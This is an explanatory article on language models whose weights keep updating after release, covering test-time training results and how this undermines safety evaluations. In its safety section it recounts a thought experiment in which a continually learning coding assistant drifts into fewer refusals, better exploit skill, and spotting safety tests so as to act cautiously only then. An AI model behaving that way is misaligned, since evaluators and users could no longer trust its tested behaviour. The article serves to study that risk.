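# How AI Models' Capabilities Change When Their Weights Keep Updating After Release

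## What does it mean for a model's weights to change after release?

An AI model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to any input. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. Developers usually fix the weights before release, so every user gets answers from the same weights until a new version replaces them. In some systems, the weights keep updating after release, either briefly on a single hard problem or repeatedly on what users send back. These updates can improve the model's performance, but they can also make it behave differently from the version that was tested.

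### How developers train, freeze, test and serve a model

Training starts from random weights. Software feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, a word or piece of a word), and the software compares that guess with the word that really came next. The comparison yields a loss, a number that grows as the guess gets worse. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next word: 1.61 if *p* was 0.2, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Calculus then gives a gradient for each weight, meaning the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update moves every weight a small step the other way:

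new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

One weight update changes a weight of 0.500 to 0.498 if the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001. A single update rarely changes anything a user would notice, but a training run makes a vast number of them.

After this first phase, pretraining, developers usually add fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes whole answers instead of predicting a known next word. A program or a person scores the answers, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. xAI's Grok 4.8 went through these stages in the usual order. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that it was in RL in November, after pretraining and before any release.

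When training ends, the updates stop, and the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that moment), tests it, and loads it onto servers. The servers run the network forward to produce text without computing a loss or gradient, so the weights don't change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news outlet Transformer, notes that praising the model in a chat doesn't change the weights either, though the company may collect that praise and train the next version on it.

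### Context, memory and weights

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot. Suppose CodeBot's training data ended in January and a software library renamed one of its functions in March. CodeBot keeps suggesting the old name, and a programmer corrects it. The effect of that correction depends on where it is stored.

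The correction may last only for the conversation. The model reads it as part of its context window, the text it can process at one time, and uses the new name for the rest of the session. This is called in-context learning. In a new session, the model uses the old name again.

The software around the model may also save a note ("this library renamed the function in March") and paste it into later sessions. Products that remember a user's name work this way. With retrieval, the software searches a store of documents, in this case the library's current manual, and adds the relevant passage to the model's input, so CodeBot can get the name right before anyone reports a mistake. Both methods give the model more text to read and leave its weights unchanged.

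A weight update uses the exchange as training data. The programmer's request is the input, the corrected line is the target, and the software runs gradient steps until CodeBot is more likely to output the new name than the old one. If that works, CodeBot produces the right name in an empty session, with no note or manual to read.

The difference is clearest when someone tries to undo the correction. Anyone can delete a bad note, but a bad weight update changes numbers that the model also uses for everything else it does, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, nobody knows how to remove a learned pattern reliably. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the model then loses whatever else it has learned since.

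*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, expresses all of this in one formula. A system has an internal state *z*, which includes its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far, and it draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). If *z* never changes, the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. Conversation and memory change *z* even when the weights are frozen, so a frozen model can still behave differently from one session to the next. The preprint cites work showing that long conversations already lower accuracy and weaken refusals in current models. If the weights are frozen, though, clearing the context and the notes restores the model that was tested.

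### Sorting the updates

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) classifies learning methods by when learning happens, where the system stores the result and what drives the update. For changes to weights alone, four properties matter most.

Updates differ first in whose model they change. An update can apply to a temporary copy used for one problem, to one user's copy, or to the model that everyone shares. Giving each copy of a large model its own full set of weights would be very expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by training a small add-on while the original weights stay frozen. *Transformer* compares the add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook and puts it at about the size of one short phone video.

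Weight changes also differ in whether the developer keeps them after the task ends. If the developer discards them, neither errors nor skill can build up from one task to the next.

The source of the training signal sets the direction of the update. The signal can be plain text, a verifier (a program that checks or scores answers, such as a proof checker), the model's own judgement of its answers, or the reactions of users. Training with a proof checker pushes the model towards valid proofs, while training on programmers' clicks of "accept" pushes it towards suggestions that programmers accept, which only partly overlap with correct code.

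Last comes frequency, which runs from several updates within one task to one every few months.

| | Whose model changes | Is the change kept? | Usual signal | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | A temporary copy, for one problem | Usually not | The task's own text or examples, a verifier, or the model itself | During each task |
| Periodic retraining | Everyone's | Yes, as a new version | Text, verifiers, collected user feedback | Every few weeks or months |
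| Live continual training | Everyone's, or one user's | Yes, and each update builds on the last | User reactions and results from software environments | Hours or days, in principle after every exchange |

Writers don't use these terms consistently. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a legal analysis, treats "test-time training" as another name for continual learning. In the narrower sense used in the table, the two differ in whether the change persists, which is the point that matters most for safety. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning from continual learning because both need a deliberate act by a developer or user. That distinction is sensible, but the difference is small in practice. A company that retrains every night and tests each version before shipping it is doing very frequent periodic retraining, but if it drops the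 test, it is effectively doing live continual training.

Some designs don't fit neatly into any row. Google's Titans architecture, which Transformer describes, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights immediately whenever incoming text is surprising.

### Capability, propensity and the scores that measure them

An update can change both a model's capabilities and its propensities. Capabilities are what the model can do at its best, and propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use, such as how readily it refuses, how honest it is, and what style it writes in. For example, Wilf-Townsend writes that continued training might let a model carry out a cyberattack that it couldn't before, or might bring back a bias that the developer had trained away. Propensities can also change in odd ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which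 rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model mention goblins more often.

A single test score reflects both a model's skill and its willingness to use it. In an invented example, evaluators ask CodeBot to exploit 100 known software flaws. At release it refuses 60 of the requests and succeeds at 20 of the other 40, for a score of 20%. After six months of updates it scores 36%. If it still refuses 60 requests but succeeds at 36 of the other 40, its skill has grown. If it refuses only 28 and succeeds at 36 of the other 72, its success rate per attempt is still 50%, and the more likely explanation is that it has become more willing. Counting refusals separates these cases fairly well but not perfectly, because the requests it used to refuse may have been the harder ones, and a model can also do poor work without openly refusing.

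The way evaluators count attempts matters as well. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a problem is right, and pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so a model with a pass@1 of 10% on some problem has a pass@10 of about 65%. For a whole benchmark, evaluators work out the figure for each problem and take the average.

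Pass@1 and pass@50 can move in opposite directions. For example, a frozen model that solves each of a benchmark's two problems on 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@50 of about 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@50 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

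Best-of-*N* samples *N* answers from a frozen model and uses a checker to pick the best. The success rate equals pass@*N* if each answer is either right or wrong and the checker is perfect, and is lower if the checker is unreliable. Best-of-*N* is the usual baseline for test-time training, because a method that updates the weights over thousands of attempts should at least beat the same number of attempts without updates.

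Gains can also be reported in percentage points or as a relative change. A rise from 10% to 15% is 5 percentage points, or a relative gain of 50%. A rise from 80% to 85% is also 5 points but a relative gain of only about 6%, even though it removes a quarter of the remaining errors. A headline that gives only the relative figure can make a small change on a low base sound large.

### Why a test result can go out of date

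When a government institute tests a model before release, it tests one checkpoint and writes a report. The report describes the model people use only because the developer then serves that same checkpoint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, which Pacchiardi and colleagues credit to the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, bases its argument on the tested and served models being the same. Once the weights update during use, users get a series of later versions that the institute hasn't tested.

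Barez imagines a CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users push back when it refuses a request, most of them for honest reasons, and updates that favour responses users like gradually make it refuse less. It may even learn to recognise the cues of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees them. The original safety report no longer describes CodeBot accurately, although nobody attacked the system or intended these changes.

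These are thought experiments, and the essay contains no measurements, but they show that a report on a fixed checkpoint can become outdated. How soon that happens is an empirical question. It depends on the size of the updates, the training signal that produces them, and whether anyone screens them before they reach users.

Evaluators can retest a model after its weights change, but Barez objects that a model which learns from every interaction will also learn from the tests and may become good at passing them. Evaluators can probably solve this by switching learning off during tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. The number of tests needed is a harder problem. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend notes, and nobody can run a full set of safety tests on every copy after every update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds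 that a released checkpoint's benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and it ranks the "loss of certification" above computing time as the main drawback of updating a model in use.

Barez did not think the problem was imminent, and in January 2026 described continual learning at the scale of frontier models, the most capable ones, as "pretty far by AI timelines". A few weeks earlier, Wilf-Townsend had found that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although the coding company Cursor was already updating a narrower product several times a day. Others expected faster progress. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in Transformer, predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*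 (2026) that Google was actively exploring models that keep learning after training ends. In February he still described current systems as largely "frozen", as Gaurav (2026) reported.

As of early December 2026, no large developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights keep updating after release. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve. Research has advanced, however. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) discusses a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model repairs a deliberately damaged version of itself by adjusting its own weights. He still describes training a model and then freezing its weights as the normal practice. Ordinary releases have also come closer together. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart in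 September, according to Last Week in AI (2026). It may well have developed the two in parallel, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast it can retrain a model, but outside evaluators had only a week with the first version before the next arrived.

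## How much does a model gain from training on a task's own examples or text?

People often show a model a few worked examples in the prompt before asking it to do something new. Test-time training also uses those examples to train a temporary copy of the weights. If there are no examples, it can use the text of the prompt instead. Measured gains range from almost 30 percentage points on unfamiliar puzzles to a rise of about 2% in the probability a model gives to the next word of ordinary web text.

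### Practising on a puzzle's own examples

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried the method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to infer the single rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. It gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

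Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind. The digits stand for colours, 0 is black, and slashes separate the rows of a 3 × 3 grid.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | 200 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 200 |
| Example B | 000 / 010 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 010 |
| Example C | 003 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 003 |
| Question | 000 / 400 / 000 | ? |

The rule is that the coloured square falls to the bottom. Training on this puzzle first requires practice questions with known answers, so the software hides A's output and has the model produce it from B and C, then does the same with B and with C. Three examples yield three of these leave-one-out tasks, or six if the two visible examples appear in both orders.

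Six practice questions are very few, so the software makes more by transforming them. If it rotates every grid a quarter turn clockwise, the squares slide left instead of falling, which makes a new puzzle with an equally consistent rule. Four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip, turn the six questions into 48, and swapping colours throughout a puzzle produces more. Akyürek and colleagues capped the total at 250 questions per puzzle.

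The software then attaches a new LoRA add-on to the model and takes a few gradient steps on the practice questions. The loss covers the hidden output and the outputs of every visible example except the first, since nobody could infer the rule before seeing an example.

The updated model answers the real question in several versions: as given, flipped, rotated, and with the examples in different orders. The software reverses each transformation and counts the answers in two rounds, first keeping the three most common within each transformation, then submitting the two most common overall. If most versions give 000 / 000 / 400 and a few leave the square where it was, the software submits both answers, and the first is correct. The software then deletes the add-on, so the next puzzle starts from the original weights.

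### The results, and which parts of the method mattered

Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned their models on synthetic puzzles before test-time training, and the baseline model also saw the examples in its prompt. On a sample of 80 puzzles, test-time training still raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model about sixfold. The paper reports this as a rise from 5% to 29%, but those figures are probably counts of puzzles, because it also describes a loss of 11 puzzles as a 38% drop, and 11 is 38% of 29. If they are counts, accuracy rose from about 6% to 36%.

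An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public set of 400 puzzles. The second figure also includes the effect of voting, so training may not account for all of the gain. The method scored 53.0% with a stronger 8-billion-parameter model from a rival project, BARC, whose own version of test-time training scored 39.3%. Combining that model with a system that writes a program for each puzzle raised the score to 61.9% (one table in the paper has 62.8%), about level with the human average of 60.2%.

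The same ensemble scored only 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers keep hidden. This score is probably the better guide to how it handles new puzzles, because the public ones had been online for years and could have been in the models' pretraining data. Akyürek and colleagues had also tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles.

The 1-billion-parameter version, which solved 29 puzzles, was also tested with one component removed or changed at a time. It solved 16 fewer without the flips, rotations and colour swaps, 11 fewer when trained on bare input-output pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one add-on, presumably because the rules interfered with each other. Dropping the visible examples from the loss made little difference. Much of the benefit therefore came from generating good practice material, and a few gradient steps on the raw examples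 would have achieved much less.

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, such as putting adjectives in the right order, with no grids to rotate. Akyürek and colleagues gave ten examples of each task to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no prior fine-tuning. It scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with the ten examples in its prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained on them. The 7.3-point gain from training is a cleaner measurement than the ARC one because both scores used the same examples and neither used voting. Training on bare input-output pairs again worked less well, at 51.5%. This time, a shared add-on did better than separate ones. The instructions make it obvious which task is which, and practice at one logic task helps with a similar one.

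### ARC entries in 2025 and 2026

Test-time training on ARC is slightly older than this work. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), traces it to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman in 2023. Earlier programs searched combinations of operations such as "flip" and "rotate" by brute force. According to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), scores were roughly 20–30% before the change, while the 2024 entries that trained on the test puzzles scored above 40%.

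The organisers then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the 2024 methods scored in the low single digits. Entrants continued to use test-time training, but with more components around it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes the third-placed entry of 2025 as fine-tuning on each task and then voting over transformed versions, much like the method above. The second-placed entry instead revised the uncertain parts of its answer over 102 rounds. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), groups such methods as "refinement loops", which repeatedly use feedback to improve a program or a model.

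The winning ARC Prize score in 2025 was 24.03%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that three other teams passed 85%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the system ran offline on concealed puzzles, so it could not call a frontier model over the internet. Faisal credits "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" for the year's progress but gives no breakdown, so the whole 67-point rise should not be attributed to weight updates. All the winning programs are open source, so someone could measure how much the updates contributed by switching them off.

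Models trained from scratch show more clearly what training on puzzles can do without pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde started a small network from random weights at test time and trained it for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using ARC's practice puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network solved 44% of the original public set, roughly the same as the 8-billion-parameter model in 2024, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a later 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

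Large models have meanwhile improved a great deal with their weights frozen. According to McGovern, reasoning models scored in the low double digits on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. The survey of March 2026 lists a system that combined different models and reached 72.9%, at about $39 per puzzle. In the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, the model plays small video games without being told the rules or the goal. The best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the standard set-up by December.

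Much depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries its notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew long. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the same model write down each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happened. Its score on the public games was 95.35%, compared with 13.33% before. (The harness reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which helped somewhat.)

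The weights stayed frozen in both cases, and the 82-point jump is far larger than the gain Akyürek and colleagues got from training. The games and models differ, so these results don't show which method is better. They do show that a study of test-time training needs a frozen baseline with a good harness. Otherwise, researchers may credit the weight update with an improvement that better notes would have produced.

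### Training on the text of the prompt

Most requests don't include worked examples, but the software can still train the model on the prompt itself, using next-token prediction as in pretraining.

Weight updates have so far been used mainly for reading long documents. A standard language model uses attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the document. Sliding-window attention reduces this computation by covering only a fixed number of recent tokens, but it loses direct access to anything older. Weight updates can store some of that older material.

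Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, explain the idea with a deliberately crippled network that has no attention and sees only the current token. Suppose a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and much later says "Dr" again. The network sees "Dr" and has no record of the name that followed it last time. Test-time training takes a gradient step at each token *x*ₜ:

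*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁), where ℓₜ = −ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁; *W*ₜ₋₁)

*W* is the network's weights and η is the learning rate. Updating the weights on the first "Dr Okafor" makes "Okafor" more probable after "Dr", so the name is now stored in the weights.

Test-time updates barely helped when the model started from ordinary pretrained weights. Ordinary pretraining selects weights that predict well without further updates, and such weights don't necessarily improve quickly when updated. Tandon and colleagues therefore changed the pretraining to use meta-learning, or learning to learn. For every training text, they ran the test-time updates, measured the loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. With this change, even the network with limited attention predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

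The full-size version has a window of 8,000 tokens and updates once every 1,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token document takes about 128 updates. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a frozen one that preserves what the model learned in pretraining. At 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, this model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster.

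The gain in prediction is small. In a 760-million-parameter model reading 8,000 tokens, the loss fell from 2.827 to 2.805, so the true next token got about 2% more probability on average. Exact recall was poor. The updated model found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. When a document is stored in a limited set of weights, they keep what helps predict the text in general, and an arbitrary number rarely helps with that.

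Tandon and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted to adapt existing ones. They left attention alone and reused a matrix *W* that is already present in many layers of the network. The model reads a chunk of the prompt with the current *W* and then updates it:

*W* ← *W* + η Σ *v*ₜ*z*ₜᵀ

Here *z*ₜ is the layer's internal activity at token *t*, and *v*ₜ is a target that encodes nearby upcoming tokens. When similar activity recurs, the matrix pushes the output towards what came next the first time. The matrix returns to its original state at the end of the document.

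The model needs extra training before it can use these updates, about 35 billion tokens in the main experiment. Feng and colleagues gave their baseline the same extra training to make the comparison fair. On RULER, a set of artificial tests of finding and tracking facts in long text, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens but fell from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000.

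Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed the target. Their method, TTT-NTP, trains the matrix towards *h*ₜ₊₁, the same layer's own internal state one token later. At test time it doesn't take gradient steps at all. It reads the prompt once, solves for the change Δ*W* that minimises

Σ ‖*P h*ₜ₊₁ − (*W* + Δ*W*) *z*ₜ‖² + λ‖Δ*W*‖²

and adds a scaled version of that change to *W* before answering. *P* is a matrix learned in advance, and λ penalises large changes. The original weights come back after each answer. Averaged over prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, RULER scores rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The form of the update matters enormously: a cruder one that skipped the rescaling in this calculation took the Llama model from 55.8% down to 12.6%.

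Ouyang and colleagues also ran In-Place Test-Time Training on the same data, and it scored below the released model in all four cases, by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Most of the apparent conflict with Feng and colleagues' results comes from the choice of baseline. The extra training alone, without test-time updates, had already lowered three of the four models by 4 to 8 points. Compared with models given the same extra training, the in-place updates changed scores by between −2.0 and +1.8 points. Feng and colleagues had also found an average gain of only about half a point for their Qwen model at these shorter lengths, and they trained on far more text. By the same comparison, TTT-NTP gained 2.6 to 10.7 points.

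On 215 LongBench-v2 questions about real long documents, TTT-NTP scored 5.6 points higher than the released Llama model and 3.7 points higher than Mistral. These gains are only 12 and 8 more correct answers, so I see them as encouraging rather than firm.

Better training beforehand can still improve this kind of memory. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) trained three small models that update a memory as they read, adding questions about facts that had appeared thousands of tokens earlier. These models scored 1.3 to 5.5 points higher on BABILong, which hides simple reasoning problems in long distracting text, than models trained on the event text alone. The test-time update rule stayed the same, so the gain came from teaching the fixed weights to use it better.

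### Updating an agent while it works

An agent, a model that takes many actions in a row, produces new text with every step. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether training the agent on that text during the task would help. Agents on long tasks often repeat commands that have already failed, even on problems they can sometimes solve.

After every five steps, the software made two gradient updates to a LoRA add-on used only for that task. The training text was the agent's latest message, the environment's latest reply, or a short progress summary. The software reset the add-on when the task ended.

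There is an obvious danger here. A stuck agent writes the same thing repeatedly, and training on that text makes it more likely to write it again. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by giving repeated text less weight in the loss. If a token belongs to a three-token sequence that has already appeared *f* times in earlier training text, its weight is

max(0.05, 1/(1 + *f*))

so new material counts in full, and a phrase with four earlier appearances counts for a fifth.

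The baseline was the same agent without updates. On 150 problems from SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix real faults in software projects, updates raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 35.6% to 38.4% and a 27-billion-parameter one's from 57.8% to 62.7%. On ALFWorld, 140 household tasks played as text, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.7% to 55.7% with the best of the three kinds of training text. The other two kinds gave gains of 4.8 and 3.6 points. Without the protection against repetition, this model gained between 0.3 and 2.4 points.

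Wang and colleagues also tested whether putting the progress summaries in the prompt worked as well as training on them. The agent scored 49.3% on ALFWorld with the summaries in the prompt, slightly below the baseline, and 54.3% after training on them. This is decent evidence that the weight update helped in a way the prompt did not, at least for this model and this way of inserting summaries. Training nearly doubled the running time. The researchers think the updates mainly keep an agent from losing track of tasks it could already do.

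### Why puzzles gain more than prose

The table gives the main results in percentage points, except for the last row.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Baseline | Result | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles, public set | 8 billion | Fine-tuned model, examples in prompt: 18.3% | 47.1%, with voting | 28.8 | Akyürek and colleagues |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 billion | Same ten examples in prompt: 50.5% | 57.8% | 7.3 | Akyürek and colleagues |
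| Household tasks in text | 9 billion | Same agent, no updates: 50.7% | 55.7% | 5.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Software repair | 9 billion; 27 billion | Same agent, no updates: 35.6%; 57.8% | 38.4%; 62.7% | 2.9; 4.9 (from unrounded scores) | Wang and colleagues |
| RULER at 64,000 tokens | 4 billion | Same extra training, no updates: 74.3% | 78.7% | 4.4 | Feng and colleagues |
| RULER, 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.6 to 8 billion | Released models: 55.8% to 81.9% | 59.7% to 86.0% | 2.9 to 4.1 | Ouyang and colleagues |
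| Predicting web text | 760 million | Attention only: loss of 2.827 | Loss of 2.805 | 0.022 lower | Tandon and colleagues |

A model gains more from this training on ARC puzzles than on web text, partly because of what it already knows. The model has probably never seen an ARC puzzle's rule in that form, and the examples specify the rule almost completely, so it can learn a lot from a few hundred practice questions. Web text resembles the pretraining data, so the model already predicts it about as well as its size allows. Attention also already gives the model access to the recent text it would be training on.

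The same pattern appears on BIG-Bench Hard with the model and method held constant. Training added 20 to 50 points on some tasks with an unusual format or strict structure, such as supplying the missing closing brackets in a sequence. But the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions (combinations of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"). Akyürek and colleagues hypothesize that the model had probably seen many such expressions in pretraining, and that evaluating them requires step-by-step working, which training on bare answers doesn't teach. They regard the question as open.

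Scoring also exaggerates the difference. An ARC answer counts only if the whole grid is right. If a model gets each cell of a 10 × 10 grid right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole grid right 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. Raising per-cell accuracy by 1.5 points, to 99.5%, increases that to about 61%. The loss on ordinary text, by contrast, is an average over every token, including the many that the model would have predicted equally well without any update.

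## How much can a model gain when a program scores its attempts?

The test-time training described so far uses examples or text that somebody else wrote. If a program can score answers, a model can also use RL to train on its own attempts at a single problem. Such systems have beaten the best earlier results on several problems in mathematics and programming, for a few hundred dollars a problem in the cheaper cases. But they also search while they train, and in the experiments that separate the two, much of the gain came from search.

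### Fifty rounds on one problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a language model on one problem at a time with a method they call TTT-Discover. One of the problems was TriMul, a calculation inside the protein-structure program AlphaFold. GPU Mode, a community of programmers, had held a competition to write the fastest TriMul kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip).

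The model is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. In each round, the software picks eight earlier solutions from a store, and the model writes 64 new kernels starting from each, 512 in all. A test program checks each kernel's answers and times the correct ones. A correct kernel's reward is inversely proportional to its running time, and a wrong kernel gets zero. The software then takes one gradient step on a LoRA add-on of rank 32 (the rank sets the add-on's size) and puts the new kernels in the store. After 50 rounds and 25,600 attempts, it returns the fastest kernel. A run costs about $500, or 2 cents an attempt.

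The software has to decide which earlier solutions to build on. If it always takes the current best, it may miss a slower design with more room for improvement. It therefore scores each stored solution *s* by

*Q*(*s*) + *c* · *P*(*s*) · √(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*(*s*))

*Q* is the best reward that any attempt starting from *s* has reached, and *P* is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. *T* counts all the expansions so far, *n* counts those that started from *s* or its descendants, and *c* sets how much the rule favours exploration. A solution's bonus shrinks as the model keeps returning to it, so the model eventually starts from solutions it has used less.

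### How the update favours the best attempt

Ordinary RL raises the average reward. That suits a model that will answer many questions, but here the user wants one fast kernel and will throw away the other 25,599. TTT-Discover instead maximises an "entropic" objective,

*J* = ln E[exp(β*R*)]

where *R* is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the highest rewards dominate. The resulting update gives each attempt the weight

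*w* = exp(β*R*) / mean of exp(β*R*)

and makes the attempt more likely if *w* − 1 is positive and less likely if it is negative. (A further term discourages the model from moving far from its original weights.) Suppose four attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 5. The mean of exp(5*R*) is 33.6.

| Reward *R* | exp(5*R*) | Weight *w* | Entropic push, *w* − 1 | Ordinary push, *R* − mean *R* |
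|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.125 |
| 0.6 | 20.1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.025 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 2.68 | +1.68 | +0.275 |

Both rules favour the best attempt in this case, but they differ when the model can choose between a safe approach and a risky one. Suppose the safe approach always scores 0.6, while the risky one scores 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise. The risky approach averages only 0.525, so ordinary RL steers the model away from it. But its average of exp(5*R*) is 28.0, against 20.1 for the safe approach, so the entropic objective favours it, which is the right choice for someone who will keep only the best result.

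A fixed β worked poorly. Late in a run, the kernels differ by only a few microseconds and their weights are all close to 1, so the model learns almost nothing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let β vary, raising it until the weights are as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts counted equally and the other half didn't count. For the four rewards above, β would be about 7.

### Results on kernels, mathematics and contests

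Paul Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups, *A* and *B*, so that the most common difference *a* − *b* between a number in *A* and a number in *B* occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give no difference more than once. As *n* grows, the lowest achievable count for the most common difference approaches a fixed fraction of *n*. Nobody knows that fraction exactly, but any explicit construction proves an upper bound on it, and a computer can check the bound quickly. The model writes code that searches for better constructions.

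The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier result and with best-of-25,600, the best of the same number of attempts by the frozen model.

| Problem | Better is | Best earlier result | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip | Lower | 1,371 µs (human) | 5,390 µs | 1,161 µs |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 (AI) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
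| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 (AI) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 (AI) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (fishing net) | Higher | 566,997 (human) | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (apple production) | Higher | 848,373,282 (AI) | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 (human) | 0.62 | 0.71 |

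The kernel takes 15% less time to run than the best human entry, which is a substantial gain. The Erdős improvement is 16 times as large as the previous one, which came from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. That system evolves programs using models whose weights stay fixed. The new improvement is still small in absolute terms, closing about 2.5% of the gap between AlphaEvolve's upper bound and the best known lower bound, 0.379005.

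TTT-Discover's margins in AtCoder's programming contests were very small. It beat the winner of contest 39 by 65 points in about 567,000, or 0.01%, and it started from another AI system's program that would already have placed fifth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including those where the method set no record. These were the second autocorrelation inequality; a circle-packing problem, where it tied the best known answer; and a second kernel competition, where it finished slightly behind the top human.

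### What the weight updates added

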